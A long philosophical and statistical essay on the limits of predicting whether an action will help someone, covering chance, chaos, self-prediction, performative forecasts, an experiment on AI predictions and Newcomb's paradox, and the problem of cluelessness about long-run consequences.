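On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe isn't deterministic. Two radioactive atoms can be identical, yet one decays today and the other in a thousand years. If so, even a predictor with complete knowledge couldn't tell when a given atom will decay. But physicists can state the probability of decay very precisely, and Ana needs only probabilities to work out an expected value.

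Suppose pure chance decides whether the brother's new employer prospers. On the first set of figures for his move, even a predictor with complete knowledge could say only that moving is worth 2.5 points on average, and the actual result would typically differ from that by about 13 points. This is *irreducible error*, the forecast error that would remain for any predictor at a stated level of knowledge. Ana would still know that moving was the better bet, and nobody could have given her brother better advice in advance.

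Chance also limits forecast accuracy in the model of Ana's choices. If chance accounted for half of the variation in how much acting helps or harms, no forecast could have an r above 0.71. With m = 0, someone who forecast that accurately would pick the option that turns out better three times in four. Nobody knows how much of the variation in people's lives comes from this kind of chance.

### Chaos

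In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. *The Open Universe*, a London Review of Books review of a book by the philosopher Karl Popper, reports that he asked believers in Laplace's predictor how accurately you must know the present to know the future to a given accuracy. Popper thought this was unanswerable, because a vanishingly small difference at the start can make an indefinitely large difference later.

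For a fixed date, the question usually has an answer, though a discouraging one. Suppose that an initial error ε₀ grows to ε₀e^(λt) after time t, and that the forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ. The forecast then lasts for

T = ln(Δ/ε₀)/λ

Each tenfold improvement in measuring the starting point extends the forecast by the same amount, ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, where λ is the exponential growth rate of errors. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, and each tenfold improvement adds about 6.6 days. To forecast a year ahead, the initial error would have to be about 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the largest final error the forecaster could accept.

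Chaos makes small errors grow, and every measurement has some error, so chaos limits what anyone can predict in practice. Chaos alone wouldn't limit a predictor who knew the starting point exactly. But it can also magnify chance events too small to notice until they affect something as large as a storm.

The error stops growing once it is as large as the system's normal variation, and forecasters can often predict that variation. For example, anyone can look up which of the two cities has wetter springs, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain in the new city on a particular afternoon next spring. Ana's question is more like asking which city has wetter springs. A gust of wind might determine which train her brother catches and so whom he marries, but such accidents can happen in either city. They give her a reason to prefer one city only if good accidents are more likely there,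 for instance because more people his age live there.

### Processes without shortcuts

An astronomer can calculate next century's eclipses without working through every day until then. For some processes, nobody knows a shortcut like this. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid switches on or off at every step according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. The rules fit in a few lines, but mathematicians have proved that no general method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever die out.

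That proof is about what happens *eventually*. A computer can find out what a pattern looks like after a million steps by running all of them. A predictor with unlimited computation could therefore answer any question about a specific date, but one with an ordinary computer might not finish before the events happen.

Coarse features can be much easier to predict than fine details. A change in the Game of Life spreads by at most one cell per step, so we know without running the game that after 100 steps every cell more than 100 cells away from a lone pattern must still be off. Similarly, Ana doesn't have to simulate her brother's brain to know that untreated severe pain would be bad for him. She might need much more detail to choose between two cities that are almost equally good for him.

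### Predicting one's own choices

Even with unlimited computation, a machine can't predict everything about itself. Suppose it must answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" Either answer would be false. Popper made a more general argument in 1950. According to Takács's work on the paradoxes of prediction, Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction from the work of Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed that systems of arithmetic leave some truths unproved. A second machine might still be able to predict the first.

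Ana's own choices affect her brother, but she may not need to predict the choice she is making now. White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* discusses an argument by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi that such a prediction is no use in making the choice. Suppose you are wondering whether to get up, and you conclude that you will probably stay in bed. This gives you no reason to stay there, because you can still get up, and once you decide to, the prediction is out of date.

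The argument doesn't apply to choices you will make later. In White's example, it would be nice to call your mother on Mother's Day, but only if you don't say anything hurtful. He thinks you may have to take into account how these calls usually go, and that it may be right not to call. Ana's case could be similar. Perhaps it would be best for her to urge her brother to go and then visit him every month, but urging him to go and giving up the visits by Christmas would be worse than saying nothing. She then needs to predict whether she will keep visiting, and her record of keeping similar promises is good evidence.

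White adds that people shouldn't exploit their own predicted failings to pursue interests they would have to set aside if they were better people. If Ana wants her brother to stay nearby, she should be suspicious of her own argument that she would never keep up the visits.

### People who want to prove a forecast wrong

A prediction about someone else can also fail if that person learns of it. In 1960 Donald MacKay imagined a scientist who examines your brain and works out what you will choose. She bases her forecast on your brain as it is before you hear the forecast. If you heard and believed it, your brain would change, and the forecast might no longer hold. She could allow for this and find a forecast that would be true if you believed it, but it might not be true if you didn't. MacKay concluded that, whatever she forecast, you wouldn't be mistaken to reject it before you chose. She can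 still be right if she keeps the forecast to herself.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argues that keeping it secret isn't always enough. His proof concerns a person who meets three conditions:

1. He cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference between his options.
2. He knows all the information that she has about him.
3. He can work out what it implies before he has to choose.

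Suppose a man has the same information as the predictor, can draw the same conclusions from it, and is determined to do the opposite of what she predicts. If the information implied that he would accept a job, he would work this out and turn the job down. So the information must either imply something false or imply nothing about which option he will choose. The predictor can't solve this problem by reversing her forecast at the last moment, because he can work out the reversed forecast too.

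Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this proof assumes, without saying so, that both the predictor and the person she is predicting can finish their calculations. The predictor has to do enough calculation to reach a forecast, since otherwise her failure shows only that she needs a better computer. The other person has to do enough to copy her calculation. But how much each needs depends on how much the other does, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that both could finish. Without this assumption, for any given person there could be a predictor who forecasts them, and for any given predictor there could be a person who evades her. It doesn't follow that there could be a person whom nobody could predict, just as there is no largest number even though every number has a larger one.

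Scriven's first condition also limits how far the proof applies to helping. Suppose Ana's brother values staying at home at 60 points and moving at 50. To meet the condition, he would have to value proving her wrong at more than 10 points. If he were choosing between treatment for severe pain, worth 60, and no treatment, worth 10, he would have to value proving her wrong at more than 50. People are less likely to choose out of contrariness when the choice matters a lot to them. Even if he did choose that way, Ana would still know that the treatment would be good for him, but not whether he would accept it.

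### A predictor inside the world

Lewis and Richardson's reply doesn't help a predictor who has to reveal her forecast. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a hypothetical box that has a red light and a green light and always flashes the one that wasn't forecast. Such a box would be easy to build and could be deterministic. A predictor who has to enter her forecast into the box before it flashes will be wrong, however much she knows and however fast she calculates.

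Ismael concludes that determinism doesn't allow someone inside the universe to foresee everything. If it did, she should be able to forecast what the box will do. The events she knows about determine the future only if nothing else exists that could interfere, and she can't establish that by collecting more local facts. Relativity makes this harder, because something too far away for anyone here to know about today may still affect what happens tomorrow. Rummens and Cuypers note that Popper distinguished determinism from scientific predictability as early as 1950.

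An observer outside the universe could forecast both the predictor's mistake and the colour that the box will flash, because the box never receives his forecast. Ana can keep most of her forecasts about her brother to herself, so that they don't affect what he does. And undetected influences from beyond the solar system are hardly the reason she can't tell whether he will like his new job.

### Announced forecasts that come true

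People also respond to forecasts, though usually less perversely than the box does. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two replies from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon, who wrote about election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon all argued that a *self-affecting forecast*, one that changes the outcome it describes once people learn of it, can still be correct.

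Let x be the announced probability of an event, and R(x) its true probability once people have heard the announcement. The announcement is correct if R(x) = x. Because R(x) is a probability, it can't be below x when x = 0 or above x when x = 1. If R is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, R(x) must equal x for at least one value of x from 0 to 1.

Suppose Ana tells her brother that his probability of lasting two years in the new city is x, and her confidence encourages him, so that the true probability becomes R(x) = 0.4 + 0.4x. If she says 40%, the true probability becomes 56%. If she says 56%, it becomes 62.4%. The correct announcement satisfies x = 0.4 + 0.4x, which gives x = 2/3, and it is correct partly because hearing it encourages him.

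She can't learn R from one conversation. Someone who makes many similar forecasts could find the correct announcement by trial and error, replacing each announcement with the frequency that followed it. With this R, each announcement would be 40% as far from 2/3 as the one before. But the method can fail when people respond more strongly. If R(x) were 1 − x, the correct announcement would be 50%, but a forecaster who began with 20% would alternate between 20% and 80% forever.

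*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem in machine learning. If a bank's model predicts that a customer is likely to default, the bank charges him more interest, which makes him more likely to default. Companies usually deal with such effects by retraining their models on new data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single model if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. That model is *performatively stable*, which means that no other model would better fit the data that results from using it.

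### When no announcement is correct

Scriven objected that people's responses aren't always continuous. Some of a candidate's supporters may desert him as soon as a forecast shows him winning, so the actual result can change abruptly when the forecast passes 50%. Suppose Ana's brother hates being taken for granted. Any probability she announces that he'll accept the job will be wrong, because the true probability becomes 30% if she announces more than 50%, and 70% if she announces 50% or less.

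Jumps also occur when institutions act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Data from Wisconsin show a jump in actual graduation at that cutoff.

Farina and Perdomo prove that a forecaster can get around such jumps by randomising. Suppose an adviser has many clients like Ana's brother. She tells a random half of them that their probability of accepting is 50%, and the other half that it is 51%. Then 70% of the first group and 30% of the second accept, or 50% overall. No single number would have fitted these results noticeably better than the numbers she used. But each client still hears a forecast that is off by about 20 percentage points, so this would help Ana little, because she needs a forecast for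 only one person.

She doesn't need a correct announcement to know what would help him, though. If moving is worth 2.5 points to him, a forecast of 50% or less is worth one point more than a higher one, because it makes him 40 percentage points more likely to go. She has a good reason not to use this knowledge, since it would mean manipulating him with a forecast she knows is false. She could instead tell him what she has learned about the company without predicting his decision.

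### Accurate forecasts that don't help

A forecaster who cares only about accuracy may have a reason to mislead people. With R(x) = 0.4 + 0.4x as before, we can score each forecast by the squared difference between x and the result, which is 1 if the brother lasts two years and 0 if he doesn't. The average error is then 0.4 − 0.4x + 0.2x². This is 0.222 if Ana announces the correct forecast of 2/3, but only 0.2 if she announces that he is certain to succeed. The true probability would then be 80%, so her announcement would be wrong, but she would get a better score because the result would be easier to predict.

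Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest error on the data it produces, and show that such a model needn't be stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that the error can be reduced by learning, which means fitting the present situation better, or by steering, which means changing the situation so that it is easier to predict.

Steering can also make people worse off. Suppose R is different, so that announcing 10% would make the probability 10% and announcing 70% would make it 70%. The average squared error of a correct announcement x is x(1 − x), which is 0.09 for 10% and 0.21 for 70%. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would therefore choose 10% and tell the brother that he will probably fail, even if lasting two years would be good for him.

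*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers how to avoid this preference in AI systems. In one method, the system chooses its forecast as if the probability of the event were fixed, then updates that probability and repeats. This produces an honest forecast, but when several are possible, which one it reaches depends on arbitrary details such as its starting point. Someone who wanted to help the brother would still have to choose between 10% and 70% based on which would be better for him.

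The record of results won't reveal the mistake. If the forecaster says 10% to a hundred such people and about ten succeed, her forecasts will look accurate, and nobody will see the sixty or so others who would have succeeded if she had said 70%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model's error can exceed the smallest achievable error by an arbitrarily large amount.

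A forecast can also be useful because it turns out to be false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in order to prevent it. If Ana warns her brother that he will be lonely by November, he may join a choir and prove her wrong. She would do better to say that he will be lonely unless he joins something, because that forecast tells him what he can change and isn't proved wrong if he joins the choir.

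### Knowing that someone has made a forecast

A forecast can affect a person who never learns what was predicted. Scriven imagines telling someone, with a smirk, that you know whether he will marry a particular woman. He may then care more about surprising you than about whether to marry her.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this kind of influence on 1,305 people. They used a version of Newcomb's paradox, in which participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the participant would take both. The researchers told participants that the prediction had already determined what was in Box B, but not what the prediction was. Taking both boxes therefore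 always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. In the comparison groups for the first two studies, a random device filled Box B by the same rules. The third study used imagined decisions, such as whether to go to another job interview, and its comparison group was not told of any prediction.

| | Gave up the sure gain after hearing of an AI prediction | Gave it up in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
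| First study | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| Second study, no interaction first | 45.0% | 15.3% |
| Second study, after interacting with the system | 42.0% | 15.3% |
| Third study, imagined decisions | 26.7% | 10.6% |

In the third study, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI, with 36.6% of participants giving up the sure gain, so the effect isn't limited to AI. The AI systems in these experiments didn't predict anything, and participants had no evidence that the systems could.

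Naito and Shirado don't call these choices irrational. Someone may treat his own choice as evidence of what the AI has predicted, and expect to find $3 in Box B if he takes only that box. If the AI is right with probability p, this reasoning gives an average of 3p for taking Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − p) for taking both, so taking Box B alone is better only when p is above 2/3. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, slightly below that threshold. People who took one box and people who took both had similar beliefs about its accuracy. Believing the AI was accurate therefore doesn't fully explain why some people gave up the dollar.

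In the fourth study, people made the choice five times and saw the results. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the rest. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% even though its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, but at least part of the rise has a simpler explanation. In the group always predicted to take two boxes, Box B was always empty, so people who took only that box got nothing and had an obvious reason to switch. Even so, 30.6% of that group took only Box B in the last round.

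The stakes were small, and the experiments don't show how people would treat a forecast about a job or a marriage. But they do show that keeping the content of a forecast private may not stop it from affecting someone. The effect went in the same direction in every study that compared people who heard of an AI prediction with people who didn't, so a helper can allow for it. If Ana asks an AI system whether her brother will take the job, she has a good reason not to tell him that she asked.

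## Long-run effects on everyone else

Ana has mostly been asking what the move would do for her brother. But whether an action is desirable depends on how it affects everyone, and that could include people who won't be born for centuries. If her brother moves, he will rent a flat that somebody else wanted, make friends and perhaps marry. His move will change those people's lives and the lives of everyone they affect.

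The effects of much smaller acts spread in the same way. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. For the rest of that day, the helper and the old lady arrive everywhere at slightly different times than they otherwise would have. They delay some people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child goes on to do is partly an effect of helping the old lady. The number of people whose existence depends on that act grows with each generation.

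Philosophers call the resulting problem *cluelessness*: having no reasonable basis for judging which of two actions has the better total consequences.

### From Moore to Lenman

The philosopher G. E. Moore described the problem in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). To show that an action is a duty, Moore says, you would have to know every event it will affect "throughout an infinite future", how good all those events are, and the same for every alternative. Since nobody can know this, he asks whether anyone can show even that one action is probably better than another. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

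1. One action is better than another if its total effects, over all future time, are better.
2. People can compare the effects of two actions only over a limited period.
3. So they have reason to prefer one action only if they can assume that better effects within that period generally go with better total effects.
4. Nobody has yet shown that this assumption is true.

Moore points out that everyday arguments all rely on the assumption in step 3. He suggests that the assumption might be justified because an action's effects shrink over time to "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". J. J. C. Smart later compared these effects to ripples on a pond. The example of the old lady counts against this justification, since replacing one person's whole life with another's is not a trifling modification.

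In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman turned Moore's worry into an objection to consequentialism. Someone who saved a pregnant woman's life many centuries ago may have saved an ancestor of Hitler, and so have contributed to the Holocaust without any way of knowing it. The argument has seven steps:

1. Many actions, including some that look trivial, affect which people will exist.
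2. The effects of this keep spreading, and in total they far outweigh the effects that anyone can foresee.
3. Nobody has any idea whether the unforeseen effects are good or bad on balance.
4. If consequentialism is true, an action's total effects determine whether people ought to do it.
5. So if consequentialism is true, nobody has any idea what they ought to do.
6. An adequate moral theory must be able to guide people.
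7. So consequentialism is not an adequate moral theory.

A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare presents a related argument against consequentialism. Starting the Holocaust also changed who would be born, so if consequentialism is true, it is almost impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. Since people can obviously tell that he did, consequentialism must be false. One reply in the handout is that history may not depend so heavily on individuals, and the Holocaust might have happened even if Hitler had never been born.

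Only the last four steps are about consequentialism. The first three are a problem for anyone who cares at all about how things turn out, and Friederich (2025) notes in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* that they may also cause trouble for other moral theories.

### Mill's appeal to experience

Forty years before Moore, John Stuart Mill answered a milder objection in *Utilitarianism*, that people have no time before acting to work out how their action will affect the general happiness. Mill replied that people have had the whole past of the human species to learn from experience how various kinds of action tend to turn out. Someone tempted to steal doesn't have to work out from scratch whether theft does harm, just as sailors go to sea with the astronomical tables already calculated.

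This is a good reply about effects that people have lived to see, but not about the ones that worry Lenman, because nobody has watched the same thousand years unfold both with a particular theft and without it. Mill also thought that most people can seldom affect the general happiness on a large scale, and otherwise need to consider only the few people concerned. Greaves's example suggests that anyone who crosses a road affects the world on a large scale, but they can't do so on purpose, since they don't know which crossing would lead to what.

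### When the unknown effects are symmetrical

Greaves shows that unforeseen good and bad effects generally don't cancel out. Suppose that helping the old lady is worth 1 unit to her and has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each as likely to add a unit as to subtract one, independently of the others. Most of these effects cancel, but their total still ends up about 80 units from zero on average, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. The chance that helping her turns out better than walking past is only 50.4%.

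The expected value of helping her is still 1 unit, because the unforeseen effects are as likely to be good as bad and so average zero. The same thing happens in the model of Ana's choices. Suppose that acting is as likely to help as to harm, and that Ana perfectly predicts the foreseeable advantage of acting, which has a standard deviation of 1 unit. Adding unforeseen effects with a standard deviation of 100 units reduces her forecast accuracy for the total from 1 to 0.01, but her average gain from using the forecast is still 0.399 units.

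Lenman calls the foreseeable good of saving a life a drop in the ocean compared with the unforeseen effects. Chappell (2023), in *The cluelessness objection*, replies that the strength of a reason depends on the size of the foreseeable good, not the size of the rest. If the unforeseen effects average zero, they don't change the expected value of saving the life, which supports his reply.

That condition is demanding. Suppose Ana's Sunday phone call is worth 1 point to her brother but has a one-in-a-million risk of leading, through chance meetings and births, to a disaster that does 10 million points of harm. If not calling carries the same risk, the expected harm is 10 points either way, and calling remains 1 point better. But if calling raised the probability of the disaster by one in ten million, it would add 1 point of expected harm and cancel the benefit to her brother.

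Lenman doubts that anyone is entitled to treat the two risks as equal. Doing so relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities should be given equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. This principle leads to contradictions if it is applied without restriction. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf and you know nothing about the colours of the covers. The chance of a red one is 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 1/5 if you divide them into red, green, blue, yellow and anything else.

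Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks some restricted version must be true, because people rely on one when they interpret medical trials. She also thinks the restricted version clearly applies here. For every story in which calling leads to a disaster, there is an equally plausible story in which not calling leads to it. It would be bizarre for Ana to consider either story likelier without a reason.

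### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves calls such cases simple and contrasts them with *complex* ones. In a complex case, there are some reasons to expect one action's unforeseen effects to be systematically better than the other's and some reasons to expect them to be systematically worse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is giving money to a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. In her lecture slides, she supposes that $3,000 saves the life of a child under five, who gains about 60 years of healthy life. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Outside funding may also make citizens less likely to demand health care from their own government. She thinks these side effects almost certainly add up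 to more than 60 healthy years for each child saved, and that nobody knows whether they are good or bad.

Suppose, with invented figures, that for each child saved the side effects either give other people 200 extra healthy years or cost them 300. If q is the probability that they are good, then

expected value = 60 + 200q − 300(1 − q) = 500q − 240

so the donation does good on average only if q is above 0.48. A donor who thinks the evidence is compatible with any q from 0.3 to 0.7 gets an expected value anywhere between −90 and +110. Setting q at 0.5 would give +10, but the principle of indifference doesn't justify this. The arguments that the world is overpopulated aren't mirror images of the arguments that it is underpopulated.

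The donor could simply settle on a value of q and act on it. Greaves also considers what follows if she should instead keep the whole range in mind, and compares three rules:

- On the liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value for every q in the range. The donor may then give the money or keep it.
- On the restrictive rule, an action is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value for any q in the range. Neither giving nor keeping is then permissible.
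- On the supervaluational rule, if an action is best for some values of q and not for others, there is no definite answer about whether it is permissible.

She thinks the third rule comes closest to explaining why such choices make people uneasy. The liberal rule puts the donor in the position of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it couldn't choose between two equally good options. Sensible people in that position just pick one without worrying.

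Complex cases also arise outside charity. Greaves says that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children can meet the same three conditions, and most people make these decisions without being paralysed. She infers that either donors shouldn't be so troubled by cluelessness or her three conditions don't explain what troubles them.

### Whether the distinction holds

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (Yim, 2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. One reason to doubt the distinction is that simple cases tend to become complex when you think about them. Ana's phone call looked simple because it might delay her brother by a few minutes either way. But regular calls may also keep him attached to home, which could affect where he works and whether he has children. These effects are systematic,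 and a tiny difference in the chance of a disaster can outweigh the value of the call.

The distinction still seems useful if treated as a matter of degree. Most effects of the call, such as whom her brother bumps into afterwards, are as likely to be good as bad. For the rest, Ana needs a reason to expect good or bad before she changes her estimate, but she may find more such reasons the longer she looks.

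Christopher Jay objected that, on views like this, whether an action is permissible can depend on an arbitrary choice of which possible results to investigate. Forschler (2022), in *Reply to Jay on Subjective Consequentialism and Deontic Variance*, answers that this is harmless, because it may result from the best strategy for people who have limited knowledge and can't think about everything. That answer is convincing for a decision about a phone call, but less so for a government that is about to spend billions and could easily pay someone to look further.

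### Repeating an action many times

Joanna Burch-Brown gives a more optimistic reply in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014). She argues that even if nobody can tell how a single act will turn out, statistical theory gives good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. Similarly, the average of many die throws is predictable even though a single throw isn't. She concludes that people should choose strategies that follow these patterns of action.

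The example of the old lady illustrates her point. One act of help has a 50.4% chance of making things better overall, but if 10,000 people each help someone, and the unforeseen effects of their acts are independent, the chance that they do good in total is about 84%. With 40,000 people it is about 98%. This also gives Mill's appeal to experience some statistical support, since a habit of helping could be reliably good even though no single act is.

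However, the acts all affect the same history, so their effects probably aren't independent. Burch-Brown also acknowledges that it is hard to say exactly when small influences cancel out. Repetition doesn't help in a complex case. If population growth is harmful, each child the charity saves adds to the harm, so the harms from many donations add up instead of cancelling out. Tyler Cowen suggested that cluelessness is a problem only for small actions, but Burch-Brown replies that larger actions probably have larger hidden effects.

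In *Chance and the Dissipation of our Acts' Effects* (2021), Derek Shiller argues that if chance events are everywhere, the effects of our acts are likely to dissipate quickly. Chance might change who is born over the next century whatever Ana does, so that each possible future is about as probable with her call as without it. This would undermine the second step of Lenman's argument when applied to acts like the phone call. Shiller's argument seems less likely to apply to a policy that steadily increases or reduces a population.

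Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about whether we know anything about the world outside our minds. Philosophers can't easily refute this scepticism, but few of them stop believing in that world. Dorsey thinks cluelessness should be no more of a problem for consequentialism than scepticism is for that belief. The comparison works better for simple cases than for complex ones, because the malaria donor has specific reasons to worry about overpopulation, while a sceptic has no specific evidence that your table is an illusion.

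### Facts about what would have happened

All these arguments depend on there being a fact about which action would have had the better consequences, even if nobody can know it. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) doubts that there is such a fact. Suppose you help the old lady instead of going to the pub. An action you didn't perform has no consequences, so the comparison has to be with what *would* have happened if you had gone. If someone would then have tossed a coin, Hájek finds it laughable to say either that it would have landed heads or that it wouldn't have. The same goes for which child would have been conceived next, and for everything that child's descendants would have done.

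Determinism doesn't help either. "If you had gone to the pub" doesn't specify whether you would have arrived 17 or 18 milliseconds past a certain second, and the difference could affect who is born. Even if God told you that the earlier arrival would lead to a future full of Einsteins and the later one to a future full of Hitlers, you couldn't time your arrival that precisely. Hájek calls this *clumsiness*, and considers it a worse problem than cluelessness because more knowledge wouldn't solve it.

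Some philosophers hold that for every unrealised possibility there is a true history of what would have followed, whether or not anyone could discover it. Hájek objects that nothing in the actual world seems to make one possible history rather than another the true one.

This matters for Ana because a benefit is a difference from what would have happened otherwise. Hájek says common sense accepts claims about short-term consequences that aren't too specific, such as that the old lady would be happier for a few minutes if you helped her. He thinks even most of these claims are false. He proposes comparing the chances of consequences given each action. For example, the chance of heads is one half no matter who tosses the coin or exactly how. Ana's table of her brother's prospects already compares chances in this way.

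### Unknown effects can still matter

Lenman concludes that people ordinarily needn't be morally concerned about the unforeseeable effects of their acts. Chappell disagrees. Suppose you must push a lever left or right, and you know only that one position will save the world. You have no basis for choosing, but it would be strange to infer that the fate of the world doesn't matter. You should badly want to know more. If Chappell is right, the sixth step of Lenman's argument fails, because a moral theory can be true even when people don't know enough to follow it.

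Joe Slater discusses a similar response in a 2026 article in *The Journal of Ethics*. Consequentialists can accept that they seldom know whether their actions are right, and deny that this makes their theory false. He adds that Lenman's argument doesn't affect *closed scenarios*, which are cases described so that massive long-run effects are impossible. For example, if the last two people in the universe will both die within the hour, and one can relieve the other's pain, consequentialists can say that she should. Slater doesn't expect many people to find either response satisfying, but he thinks their dissatisfaction may reveal something about what they demand from a moral theory.

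### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The malaria donor can at least name the effects she is unsure about. Engineers who adopted CFC refrigerants in the 1930s as a safer replacement for toxic gases couldn't have listed ozone damage among the risks, because scientists didn't identify that danger until the 1970s. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) calls this kind of ignorance unawareness and bases an argument for cluelessness on it. It is hard to see how anyone could properly calculate an expected value without knowing the possible outcomes. Assigning some probability to "something else" is not enough, because the calculation also needs a value for that outcome.

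Some researchers have recently looked for a way to act despite this. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, develop the intuition that people should set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. Clifton (2025), in *Bracketing cluelessness*, defines this in terms of "locations of value". If each person counts as one location, the malaria donor could set aside the people for whom she can't tell whether the donation is good or bad, and give the money because it is good for the child. But this rule for choosing provides no evidence that the effects she sets aside are small.

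### One person, over a few years

Ana doesn't need to settle any of this to make her original forecast. She wants to know whether her brother will be better off over the next few years if he moves, and that doesn't depend on how the move affects his great-grandchildren or the strangers on his new bus route.

Possibilities she hasn't thought of matter less here because there is a limit to how much his life can change. On a scale from 0 to 100, moving can't be more than 100 points worse than staying. If she expects moving to be 2.5 points better, even the worst overlooked possibility would have to be more than about 2.4% likely to reverse the comparison. For a treatment for severe pain that she expects to be 50 points better than no treatment, it would have to be more than one-third likely. Overlooked possibilities may therefore matter when two options are close, but they are unlikely to reverse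 a forecast that relieving severe pain will be good for him.

Someone deciding whether to move to a new city may still face conflicting reasons within their own life, as Greaves says people often do when choosing a job. But they can visit the city and talk to people who moved there, and within a year or two of moving they will know how they are doing. Nobody will get that kind of feedback about how an action affects other people over the next thousand years.

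Cluelessness does threaten the step from "this will benefit him" to "this is the best thing to do for everyone". Ana can take that step if she has no particular reason to think his move would systematically help or harm other people. If his new employer makes weapons, she has such reasons, probably on both sides, and she can't weigh them just by knowing that he would be happy there.

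## Whether human failures show that prediction is impossible

Some sceptics argue that nobody can predict whether an action will help or harm another person, because people who try to help others often harm them even within a year or two. People's predictions do have a poor record. Relatives misjudge about a third of patients' treatment choices, and behavioural scientists expected gym programmes to work about nine times as well as they did.

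The argument fails as a deduction. The mistakes show how certain people did with the information and methods they had, but the conclusion covers every predictor, with any information and any method. To fill this gap, the sceptic assumes that people who sincerely wanted to help wouldn't go wrong so often if anyone could predict the effects. But Bob sincerely wanted to feed his children, and he could have found out that the hamburger was rotten by looking at it. Frequent mistakes also don't show that the forecasts were useless, because a forecast that is often wrong can still improve choices on average.

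A similar inference has failed in weather forecasting. Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, and others doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well just by learning from past weather, and one estimate was that this would take 10³⁰ years of records. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI models trained on about 40 years of records now rival the best physics-based forecasts. The estimate was for a method that finds a past day closely resembling today and looks at what followed. Neural networks instead learn how the weather changes over a few hours, and they can apply what they learn about one region to another.

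### What repeated failure can show

Failures can still be evidence that an outcome is unpredictable. Suppose you think an outcome has a 50% chance of being predictable, and that if it is, any one team of researchers has a 5% chance of working out how to predict it. One team's failure raises the probability that the outcome is unpredictable from 50% to about 51%. If 160 teams try independently and all fail, that probability rises above 99.9%.

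But the teams' chances are seldom independent. Suppose all 160 use the same data, and there is a 50% chance that the data lack some essential fact even if the outcome is predictable. Their failures then raise the probability that the outcome is unpredictable only to 67%. Failures of different kinds would be stronger evidence. If varied methods all stop at the same level of accuracy, and don't improve when researchers give them better data, a real limit becomes the most likely explanation.

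### Three sources of error

A forecaster can go wrong because she lacked information, because she used it badly, or because nobody at the stated level of knowledge could have done better. Suppose an adviser predicts how content people will be a year after moving, on a scale from 0 to 100. Here are invented errors for her forecasts and three others:

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The same guess for everyone | 400 |
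| The adviser's forecast | 340 |
| The best forecast from the facts she has | 300 |
| The best forecast from all obtainable facts | 180 |

The adviser's error of 340 consists of 40 from poor use of information, 120 from missing information and 180 that is irreducible. These parts add up exactly if the "best" forecast from a set of facts is the average outcome among everyone who shares those facts. The obtainable facts would account for 55% of the variation in contentment, although the adviser barely beats a constant guess. A sceptic who saw only the top two rows might wrongly conclude that contentment is unpredictable.

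Nobody can observe the bottom two rows directly, but researchers have a way to detect each part of the error:

- To detect poor use of information, they give a formula the same facts as the adviser and see whether it predicts new cases better.
- To detect missing information, they add a new kind of data and see whether the error falls.
- To detect irreducible error, they run the same process several times from the same start. If the results differ, nobody who knows only the start could have predicted the differences.

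Each method can make a predictable outcome look unpredictable. A formula may do no better than the adviser because it is a bad formula, and data may not help because they are the wrong data. Two runs have "the same start" only in the respects that the researchers controlled, so a predictor who knew more about the start might still have predicted their different outcomes.

### Formulas against clinicians

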